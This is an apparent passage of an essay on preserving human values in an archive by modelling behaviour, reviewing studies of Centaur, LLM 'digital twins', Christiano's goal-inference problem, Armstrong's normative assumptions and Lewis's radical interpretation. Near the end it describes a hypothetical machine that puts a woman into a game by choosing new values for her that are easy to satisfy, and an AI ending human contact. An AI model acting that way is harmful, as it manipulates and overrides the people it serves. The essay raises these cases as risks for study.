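Because values and biases are so hard to separate, an archivist might instead train a model to reproduce how people behaved and store it with the record for later readers to query. They could use it to predict what the woman with the phone would do or say in a given situation without knowing whether she likes scrolling or lacks self-control. Language models have made this much more practical than it was a few years ago.

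### Why prediction escapes the theorem

Compatible pairs all make the same predictions wherever the policy is known, so a forecaster can fit the policy directly without choosing among the five readings of the phone log. Machine learning researchers call this *imitation learning*. Rawat and Rust describe it as ordinary supervised learning from situations and the actions taken in them, which doesn't assume that the actions were optimal.

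Behaviour can also show which of two predictive models is better. A common score is the average *negative log-likelihood*,

−(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*a* | *s*),

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took, and the sum runs over *N* actions. Lower scores are better. On the phone log, a model that gives scrolling a probability of 70 per cent scores 0.61, while one that gives it 50 per cent scores 0.69. Behaviour provides no such score for a model of what she values.

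But an ordinary record covers only some situations, and the readings can imply different behaviour in others. For example, a log of her nights does not show how often she would lock her phone at breakfast, and the present bias and taste readings imply different frequencies. A model stored for later readers therefore has to work in situations missing from its training data.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broadest attempts to build such a model. The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every session as text. They used this dataset, Psych-101, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and named the result Centaur. The fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained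 additional ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent, then on experiments not included in Psych-101. The table gives negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
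| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what the participant did, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. This is good evidence that a model can predict people in conditions moderately different from those it was trained on.

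Later tests suggest that some of this success has little to do with understanding the situation. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes an experiment on four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best. The researchers replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Anyone who obeyed would have pressed J every time, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Its predictions were worse than with the true instructions, so it had made some use of them. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of people's earlier choices. Without that history, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

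Readers asking about a new situation would have no earlier choices to give the model, so they would have to let it act alone, with each simulated choice added to the history for the next. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which one of two options usually pays out for 50 rounds, after which the odds swap. A model that predicts players will repeat their last choice is right on most rounds, but when it generates the choices itself, it tends to repeat one option for ever. Centaur switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them.

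Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur behaved in a human-like way when it acted alone in three tasks. Namazova and colleagues found that in one of those tasks it did not show the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. The two teams checked different statistics, so a simulation can evidently look human by one measure and not by another.

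*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and that the same method would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. This need not matter for forecasting. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold. But it does mean that Centaur's predictions of what people would do don't explain why they would do it.

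### Simulations of particular people

Psych-101 contains little information about differences between people, so a snapshot built on it would give little indication of which people wanted what. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that its participants are mostly from rich Western countries. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, and two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

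The researchers first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model information about a person, told it to imitate her, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They withheld her answers to those questions.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
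| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews help, and the best simulations in the table come fairly close to people's own consistency. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 per cent.

The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, they missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the average choice for everybody. Adding interviews and surveys did not help. The simulated players also came closer than real players to the choices that would earn the most money. Two hours of conversation therefore seem to reveal much more about what people will say in a survey than about how they will share money with a stranger. Several of the researchers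 founded companies that simulate people after they had designed the study and collected the data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built a simulation of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their simulations 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the simulations scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between a simulation's answers and the person's was only 0.20. Changing the underlying language model, including to Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference.

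In the first study, many of the survey questions concerned subjects that the interviews had covered, and the researchers estimated that a transcript stated or implied the answer to about half of them. The second study, by Peng and colleagues, included many unpublished questions and experimental designs. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option. The simulations showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, which the language model's training data probably described, but failed to show it in a new one. Readers of a snapshot would mostly be asking new questions, so the second study is probably the better guide to how well they would do.

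The errors also followed a pattern. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulations' answers varied less than people's, so an archive of those answers would understate how much people disagreed. The simulations also knew more than people did, were more accepting of hiring algorithms, and reported using TikTok less. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that, on tasks designed to reveal biases, simulations behaved more like the rational agents of economic theory than like people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error may mean only that a model stays close to what is typical of the population.

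The simulated people were more rational than the real ones and also more favourable to technology. Nobody had decided which behaviour counted as a mistake, so a later reader using the simulation as a guide to people's values would have no way to tell which differences came from removing mistakes and which came from changing the values.

### Doing better than the people in the record

Suppose we had a perfect model of everyone in the record. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

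Making a model of a person more accurate does not help a machine do better than her, because a perfect model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better, the machine has to depart from what she would do, and something has to specify where. A model of her mistakes does this and, by implication, specifies which of her behaviour to keep. Christiano therefore calls it "the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

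The usual training methods can't supply it, because they reward accuracy. Suppose a programmer decides that the phone's owner would be better off asleep, and adjusts a model of her to predict sleep on 90 per cent of nights. The model's score on her log worsens from 0.61 to 1.64. Further training on the log would remove the adjustment, whether or not the programmer was right.

An exact copy of someone has the same regret as she does in the situations she faced, so a helper who copied her could not do worse for her than she did herself. The obvious way to improve on the copy is to remove the noise by always doing what she does most often. The table gives the average regret per night if her log reflects either a taste for scrolling worth 0.847 or present bias with sleep worth 0.2 more.

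| What the helper does | Regret if she likes scrolling | Regret if she has present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her, scrolling on 70% of nights | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Always does what she does most often | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always does the opposite | 0.85 | 0 |

Removing the noise gives a helper that always makes her most frequent choice. That helper is perfect if the choice is right and worse than the copy if it is wrong, so calling it an improvement requires an assumption about her planner.

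Christiano thinks that simple assumptions about error are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. One of his readers suggested that when someone's preference is unclear, a machine should protect her ability to act for herself, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. That may be wise, but it assumes that her freedom matters more than her sleep, which her log does not show either.

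### Danish cars and other changes without a precedent

Economists make a similar distinction. According to Rawat and Rust, *reduced-form* models summarise behaviour without inferring preferences, so they don't need to assume that people are rational. They can predict the effects of some policies if similar policies have varied enough in the past. *Structural* models infer preferences, which lets economists predict the effects of changes with no close precedent and judge whether people would gain from them.

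Denmark's tax on new cars has hardly varied, so simulating other tax rates called for a structural model. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash testing. In a reform simulated by Gillingham and colleagues, revenue rose, emissions fell and most citizens were better off.

The revenue and the emissions depend only on what people do, so an excellent simulation of Danish drivers might have predicted both without anyone inferring what the drivers valued. But it could not have shown that most citizens would be better off. Suppose a simulated driver buys a newer car after the tax cut. She may value it at more than she pays, or she may have underestimated her petrol bill, and the sale looks the same either way. The structural model can be used to assess her welfare because it is built on the assumption that she buys what is best for her given what she believes.

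A snapshot's readers would ask about changes much larger than a new tax, including some that nobody faced before its cut-off date. A language model would still answer by drawing on what people did and wrote about similar things. The answer might be right, but nobody could check it. Peng and colleagues found faults in their simulations by asking the same people the same questions, which will be impossible once those people have died or changed.

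Archivists would also have to store the model itself. Park and colleagues caution that the commercial model they used may change between versions. A newer model could fill gaps in the old interviews with attitudes from the readers' own time, and those readers might then conclude that people's values had hardly changed.

### Asking the simulated people to reflect

Readers could also use the simulations to find out which choices were mistakes, without having to judge this themselves. They could give the simulation of the phone's owner accurate information about sleep, plenty of time, and the best arguments on each side, and then ask what she would want rather than what she would do at eleven at night. The information should correct any false belief behind her scrolling, and asking her far from bedtime should reduce the effect of any present bias.

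This is probably the best use of a behaviour model, but it reintroduces a normative assumption. Her verdict is behaviour too, like any other answer she gives. Treating it as a statement of her values assumes that what she would conclude under those conditions should take precedence over what she does at night, and even a perfect prediction of her verdict would not support that assumption. Many people would accept the assumption about themselves, and it seems much safer than assuming that people always choose what is best for them. But people who accept it because they have thought it over are already relying on it.

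Somebody also has to choose the conditions of the simulation. Suppose readers run it 100 times with the arguments for sleep first, and 100 times with the arguments for enjoying the evening first. The simulated woman favours sleep in 80 of the first set of runs and 45 of the second. Averaging the two gives a majority for sleep, but the readers had to decide that both orders should count equally. They would also have to decide how long she should reflect, whom she could talk to, and whether to stop if she started to become a different sort of person. Christiano doubts that there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do, and a perfectly reflective one seems no easier to define.

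Long reflection would also rely on present-day simulations where they seem weakest. The model would have to run for a long time on its own output, and Centaur did not adjust to a change in the odds when it ran this way. Peng and colleagues found that their simulations matched people less well on socially sensitive questions and seemed biased towards respectable answers. A simulated person asked whether she wasted her evenings might therefore give an answer that reflects the language model's bias instead of the real person's opinion.

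While the people in the record are still available, archivists could reduce this risk by asking some of them to reflect for a week under set conditions, then comparing their verdicts with the simulated ones. A close match would show that the simulations predict what people conclude after a week's thought, but not how much weight those conclusions deserve when the same people keep scrolling.

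## Which assumptions must be stored with the record

Archivists who want later readers to learn people's values from a record of behaviour must store normative assumptions with it. Readers need these assumptions, which the behaviour does not contain, to choose among explanations that fit the record equally well. Archivists must also store the facts about the period that readers need to apply the assumptions.

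### What a normative assumption does

Suppose two compatible pairs, (*p*, *R*) and (*p*′, *R*′), both produce the policy π. A normative assumption is a rule that changes the odds between them, which no observation can do:

new odds = old odds × weight of (*p*, *R*) / weight of (*p*′, *R*′).

Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to use such a rule. An observer can build the weights into the starting probabilities or apply them when a particular observation arrives. For example, when someone complains about noise, a rule to believe such complaints might multiply the odds that she values quiet by 20.

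The assumption that a phone log is accurate is not normative, because someone could check the log against another device. But it is a normative assumption that a decision the phone's owner makes at noon counts for more than one made at night, since people could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything the owner will ever do.

Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's values, rather than a way of discovering them. One reader objected that this takes for granted that there is no independent truth about values. If there is such a truth, a stored assumption could be false without any behaviour ever contradicting it. Archivists have to state their assumptions on either view, so they need not settle the dispute.

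Human values may be very complicated, but the assumption that identifies them could be much shorter than a full description of them. Armstrong illustrates this with an artificial agent whose program an observer can read. A search procedure looks in the program for a part that assigns numbers to histories, a second part that turns those numbers into actions, and a guarantee that the agent always acts by running the second part on the first. If it finds all three, it returns the first part as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward function that is zero everywhere. The procedure stays the same length however long the agent's reward function is.

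A procedure can make these checks for many programs, but none can make them for every possible program. Such a procedure would find no such tidy parts in a human brain and would return zero. Armstrong wants a longer procedure that works on humans, and he sees no reason it must be as complicated as the values it extracts. That makes a short list of assumptions possible in principle, though nobody has written the longer procedure.

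Until somebody does, archivists would have to assemble the assumptions by hand. They would need at least eight kinds.

| Subject of the assumption | What to store |
|---|---|
| How people choose | Formulas or working code, a range for each parameter, and the tasks they apply to |
| Beliefs and options | Surveys of what people believed, the news and textbooks they had, prices, and what was on the screen |
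| A known value | A few outcomes whose value hardly anyone disputes, and the unit of measurement |
| Mistakes | Labelled choices, with who labelled them, when, and in answer to what question |
| Testimony | Each statement with its audience, its purpose and what the speaker stood to gain |
| Inner processes | Measurements of the brain and body, with what people said they were thinking |
| Charity | A description of what people of the time considered reasonable and good |
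| The cut-off date | The reasons for choosing it, and data from well before it |

### How people choose and what they know

A model of rationality can rule out many readings of a record. If archivists state that the phone's owner is noisily rational with a positive choice precision, they assume that, apart from some present bias, she is more likely to choose an option the more she values it. This rules out the readings in which she acts against her values or purely from habit. It doesn't settle how strong her present bias is, and the archivists could be wrong about which biases she has.

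One way to derive a model from a general principle is to assume that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want models that take these limits into account. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many biases might even have been optimal in the environments where humans evolved. But they think that working this out would be extremely difficult, and that it would wrongly treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, so that using contraception, for example, would usually count as a mistake.

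Storing a range for each parameter is safer than storing a single number, because a slightly wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. With a range, readers can check whether a conclusion holds for every value in it.

Data on beliefs can narrow that range. In the present bias reading, scrolling is worth 1 and a good night's sleep 1.2. With those rewards and the same choice precision, the log requires that

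κ × (her estimate of the chance that an early night leaves her rested) = 0.7.

If she is certain she will feel rested, κ is 0.7. If she thinks the chance is 0.9, κ is about 0.78, and if she thinks it is 0.7, κ is 1 and she has no present bias. A survey of her beliefs from the time could therefore replace a guess about κ. It would not show how much she values sleep, and it could mislead if the belief she reports differs from the one she acts on at eleven at night.

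A reference point of known value can fix the scale. Suppose everyone agrees that coffee is worth 1 unit more to her than tap water, and she picks coffee 199 times out of 200. Her log-odds are ln 199 = 5.3, so her choice precision is 5.3. If her precision is the same at night, a simple taste for scrolling must be worth 0.847/5.3 = 0.16 units, rather than the 0.847 implied by a precision of 1. If she chooses drinks more reliably than bedtimes, however, 0.16 is too low. This reference point also can't reveal present bias, because she would get either drink immediately.

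### Mistakes and the people who identify them

Labelling some choices as mistakes rules out every pair of values and assumptions about rationality under which those choices were the best available. Someone has to decide which choices to label as mistakes, just as someone has to decide which choices economists count as relevant to welfare.

The phone's owner could label which of her late nights were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her doctor could label them instead, but a doctor who treats exhausted patients all week might call every late night a mistake, even the one when she stayed up because a friend abroad needed to talk. Recording who made each label would let readers compare the two sets, but that wouldn't protect them from an error that everyone made at the time. The American Psychiatric Association classified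 homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so in an archive that relied on the experts of 1970, many people's love would have been labelled a symptom of mental illness.

### When to believe what people say

Armstrong suggests treating feelings and expressions of regret as evidence of values. Here "regret" means the emotion, not the calculated shortfall it has meant so far.

In one example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Without further assumptions, she may simply like saying these things. If her expressions of regret are true, she prefers the sword, but this does not show that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to hide the fact, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she blurts out the truth.

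Simplicity alone cannot settle her values, but it can help once a normative assumption has excluded the worst alternatives. Observing more of her behaviour then becomes useful. If she repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says she is glad to have it, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that she is competent.

However, the assumption depends on context. For example, people thank a beloved but formal relative for presents they dislike. Armstrong proposes asking people which expressions of regret they consider genuine, but this requires trusting those answers too. One reader also imagined a person who regrets everything she does.

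Suppose one person expresses regret after 60 per cent of the choices that were bad for her and 5 per cent of those that were good. She is 12 times as likely to express regret after a bad choice as after a good one, so her regret is strong evidence that a choice was bad. If another person's percentages are 90 and 80, she is only about 1.1 times as likely to, and her regret is weak evidence. Nobody can calculate these percentages without already knowing which choices were bad, so archivists would have to assume the percentages, at least for some kinds of statement.

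### What Alice's brain could add

Alice, the poker player with a full house, calls Bob's bet either to win his money or to charm him by losing. She can see seven cards, and only one of the 990 possible combinations for Bob's two cards beats her. She may want money and judge by the cards, which give her a 99.9 per cent chance of winning, or she may want to lose and judge by Bob's confident manner, in which case she may think her chance is only 20 per cent.

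In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong accepts that letting Alice glimpse Bob's cards would normally show whether she wants money or love. On seeing his winning pair of tens, she should fold if she wants money and call if she wants love. Her reaction to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends would normally settle the question too. But an Alice who wants love could still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. People dismiss this possibility because such an Alice does not fit their idea of a human being.

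Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to understand one another and giving them to the machine. A critic replied that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the values themselves. Armstrong agreed but did not think either task was impossible.

Armstrong prefers to look inside the agent, where the two versions of Alice reach the same call by different steps. To find the signal that represents her estimate of her chance of winning, he would look for one that predicts her actual chance. For example, a signal that is on when she holds the better hand and off when she doesn't might be her estimate.

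Identifying a signal that tracks the true state of play requires a lot of data, because some signals will match it by accident. A signal that switches at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the true state of play in 20 hands. If a brain scan records a million independent signals, it will more likely than not contain at least one false match. Testing the signal on new hands would expose most accidental matches, but this is possible only while Alice is available.

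Even if Alice's brain signals are labelled correctly, someone must still decide which of them express her values, because when she imagines what Bob wants, her brain represents his wishes as well as her own. The same critic raised this difficulty and expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could make the necessary measurements within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values. For now, a large archive could include such measurements for only a few people, and readers would have to assume that the rest were similar.

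### Charity towards people in the past

The philosopher Donald Davidson considers a related problem in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). An interpreter who knows neither a stranger's language nor the details of what he believes must work out both together. If the stranger points at a whale and says a word, the word may mean "sea animal", or it may mean "fish" and he mistakenly believes that whales are fish.

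Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more information, including every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and how he would behave in other circumstances. Lewis then asks what determines Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, and proposes six principles taken from common sense.

Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that give Karl, the person being interpreted, good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis borrows Davidson's description of an interpretation that "finds him consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter judges what is true and good by their own standard. Lewis defends this against the complaint that it is only our opinion by replying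 that the alternative is to go by an opinion we don't hold.

The principle of charity, which has interpreters assume that other people mostly share their values, is reasonable for understanding neighbours but could make a value snapshot misleading. Readers would consult the snapshot because AI might have changed their values, and charity would lead them to read those values into the past. A generation that spent ten hours a day in a game might conclude from a phone's records that its owner loved her evenings. Archivists would therefore have to store a standard of interpretation from their own time and ask readers to use it even if they no longer agreed with it.

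In Lewis's more careful version, the interpreter looks for one way of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, that could have led both people to their present views, given their different histories. Readers could then attribute to the phone's owner the mistakes her newspapers encouraged, which is a good reason to store the newspapers. But this version assumes that the readers and the phone's owner have at least roughly the same basic values, and a snapshot is supposed to help readers find out whether they do.

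Charity also allows interpreters to disagree at any one time. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same woman in three ways. They argue that existing decision theory can't provide the missing precision, because each version leaves several interpretations open, does not apply to ordinary people, or needs information the interpreter cannot get.

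Data about other people could help in practice. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only being of his kind. Readers who knew how most people of the time felt about sleep would have a better first guess about how the phone's owner felt, unless she was unusual.

### The cut-off date as a judgement

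Choosing a cut-off date means judging which influences damage people's values. Archivists who choose 2026 would read the log of 70 nights of scrolling as evidence of what people valued, while a cut-off of 2006, before the iPhone, would make it evidence of what phones did to them.

Someone who starts playing a new game all day may have changed her values, or the game may have overridden them. In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann combine two possible planners with two possible sets of values. Under the planner in which the game overrides her values, she plays once the game arrives, whatever those values are.

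| Planner | Values | Account of her later behaviour | Fits the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Changed | She came to love the game | Yes |
| Overridden after the game arrives | Unchanged | The game captured her | Yes |
| Overridden after the game arrives | Changed | The game captured her, but happened to make her do what she now wants | Yes |
| Rational throughout | Unchanged | She should be playing as little as before | No |

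More data from after the cut-off can't show which of the three accounts that fit is correct. Archivists who declare that the earlier values are the real ones have chosen the account in which the game captured her. They may have good reasons, but they should store those reasons and a list of the influences that worried them. Readers could then disagree about one influence without rejecting the whole snapshot.

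The length of the recording period also matters. Armstrong notes that values taken from a short period can reflect momentary urges, while a longer period leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

Archivists might prefer to store probabilities instead of choosing one account, but this creates a danger that Armstrong and Mindermann also describe. Suppose ordinary life is worth 10 to someone by her original values, and life in the game is worth 5. By the new values that the game would give her, it is worth 1,000. A machine thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new values would really be hers. It calculates

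0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95,

which is more than 10, so it puts her in the game. The machine can also choose which new values to give her, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy. If the archivists had limited the value of any life to 20, the sum would be only 5.15, and the machine would leave her alone. They would therefore need to store limits on the stakes as well as probabilities, and to defend the limits they chose.

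### Adding entries to the phone log

The log shows scrolling on 70 of 100 nights, which fits all five readings: taste, present bias, false belief, reversal and habit. Suppose archivists add three entries to the log.

In a survey, the phone's owner writes that an early night always leaves her rested. Her answer rules out a false belief as the explanation for her behaviour, provided that she acts on her stated belief at night.

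The day after the log ends, she installs a blocking app that has her choose each noon whether to lock her phone that night. As with the choice at breakfast, she would say yes on 68 per cent of days with present bias, but on only 30 per cent under taste or reversal. One yes favours present bias by only 0.68/0.30, or 2.3 to 1. If she says yes on 68 of the next 100 days, the odds rise to nearly 20 trillion to 1. But this figure is correct only if her rewards and choice precision are the same at noon as at night.

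The app does not rule out habit as an explanation, because a planner that ignores rewards can also say yes on 68 per cent of days. It also does not rule out a mirror image of present bias, which reverses both her values and her way of choosing. Under that explanation, scrolling is the better option by 0.2, and she makes exactly the same choices as before.

Finally, she signs a statement that she regrets the nights she spent scrolling. If signed regret identifies the worse option, then she has values and sleep is better for her. This rules out both the habit explanation and the mirror-image explanation.

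| Entry | Readings it removes | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief about sleep | False belief | She acts on the beliefs she states |
| 68 yeses to the blocking app in 100 days | Taste, reversal | Her rewards and choice precision do not change between noon and night |
| Signed statement of regret | Habit, the mirror image of present bias | Signed regret identifies the worse option |

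Anyone who rejects an assumption must reconsider the readings it ruled out. Some strange readings are consistent with all three entries. For example, she may choose sensibly at noon and systematically choose the worse option at night, for reasons unrelated to delay. Sleep is still better for her on that reading, so readers who want to know what she valued can ignore the difference, but somebody designing a treatment cannot.

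### Interpreting the assumptions

The stored assumptions are also human statements, so readers have to interpret them. A later reader might learn the word "regret" from business letters that begin "We regret to inform you", and conclude that signing a statement of regret was a formality. Archivists could add a note distinguishing sincere regret from polite regret, but readers would have to interpret the note too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy thesis implies that there can never be one correct way of determining what people mean and believe.

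Formulas avoid part of the problem, since 0.7 × 1.2 will still be 0.84. But the formula does not show that 1.2 stands for the value of sleep. Labelled examples help with that, and a large archive would show how people used "regret" in thousands of situations. Historians understand many letters from ancient Rome this way. The regress is probably manageable for words that people use consistently. It is more serious for "manipulation", because people already disagree about what the word covers, and a value snapshot would depend heavily on it.

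Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and within one person, so the judgements stored in an archive would depend on whom the archivists asked and when.

Moral judgements can shift within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

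On average, people changed their answers to the repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to use fewer features as the study went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither.

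If changes in a person's answers are independent random errors, archivists can reduce their effect by repeating the question. Suppose someone gives an answer that differs from her usual one 20 per cent of the time. A single answer is then wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the majority of answers from five sessions is wrong only 6 per cent of the time. If she instead changed her mind after the second session, the majority favours the view she held for more sessions. Archivists should keep every answer with its date, and note any new information or argument she met between sessions.

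An error in the assumptions could also outlast anyone able to correct it, since the people recorded in an old archive can no longer object to being misinterpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions taken with high confidence. At the very least, archivists should keep the raw records of behaviour separate from the values they infer from them, so that readers can reject an assumption and start again.

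### Storing rival assumptions

Archivists could store several sets of assumptions instead of choosing one, and record how many people supported each. If 600 of 1,000 people thought the late nights were mistakes and 400 did not, readers should see both numbers and who was in each group. Later readers could then tell a judgement that almost everyone shared from one that barely won a majority.

Readers could keep every set of values that fits at least one stored model and avoid actions that are very bad under any of them. This caution can achieve more than it could if every reward function were possible, because the stored assumptions narrow the range of values to consider.

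Caution works best for extreme outcomes. Armstrong imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Nearly all plausible accounts of human preferences would count that as terrible, even if they disagreed about much else. Caution helps less with the phone, as the following nightly regrets show.

| Policy | Taste, with choice precision 1 | Taste, with choice precision 5.3 | Present bias |
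|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll every night | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sleep every night | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the archive contains the present bias model and the taste model with a choice precision of 1, scrolling has the smaller worst-case regret, 0.20 against 0.85. If the taste model's choice precision is 5.3, sleeping has the smaller worst-case regret, 0.16 against 0.20. Both versions of the taste model fit the log exactly. A cautious reader therefore still needs a common unit of value, such as the difference between coffee and water, and has to assume that it applies at bedtime.

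Storing a wide range of models can also make every action unacceptable. Suppose one model treats all late-night scrolling as a disaster and another treats any restriction on adults as a disaster. A reader who refuses to do anything that is bad under either model can neither lock the phone nor leave it unlocked. Excluding one of the models, or giving it less weight, requires a further normative assumption.

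### Armstrong's plan and its critics

Armstrong has set out a research agenda for combining such assumptions into a single account of one person's values. It starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mind while holding most things constant, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor. He openly says that treating these as the components of her values is a normative assumption. Brief hypothetical questions would bring out more of these preferences without leading her far from how she already thinks. The agenda would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because her ordinary concepts might not apply there.

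Her views about her own preferences would then adjust the weights. Suppose the phone's owner gives feeling rested a weight of 5 and enjoying her phone a weight of 3, so sleep outweighs the phone by 2. If she wishes she had more self-control, and this halves the phone's weight, sleep outweighs the phone by 3.5. If she instead wishes she were less strict with herself, and this halves the weight on feeling rested, the phone outweighs sleep by 0.5. The order and wording of the questions could therefore affect the answer, and Armstrong wants to limit how much the questioner can influence it.

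Stuart Armstrong gave his approach at least a 10 per cent chance of making safe AI possible. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the approach relies too much on parts that humans design by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced such parts with larger models and more computing power. The critic also suspects that much of the difficulty lies in getting people's partial preferences in the first place, and distrusts people's advice about how to revise those preferences, because some of it would be disastrous if a machine followed it.

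One reader replied with a simpler procedure, in which a system finds every reasonable way to generalise from what people have said, constructs cases where those generalisations disagree, and asks people about those cases. The critic doubted this would be enough, since people contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases and may not have thought about them for long.

Archivists can still use the suggestion to decide what to ask before the cut-off date. From the night log alone, they could work out that taste and present bias imply different choices by the phone's owner at noon, and offer her the blocking app while she could still use it. They could do the same for disputes about work, religion or medicine, and store the answers with the conditions in which people gave them. But they can only ask about the disagreements they notice, and some will become apparent only when later readers face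 a choice that nobody in the archive imagined.
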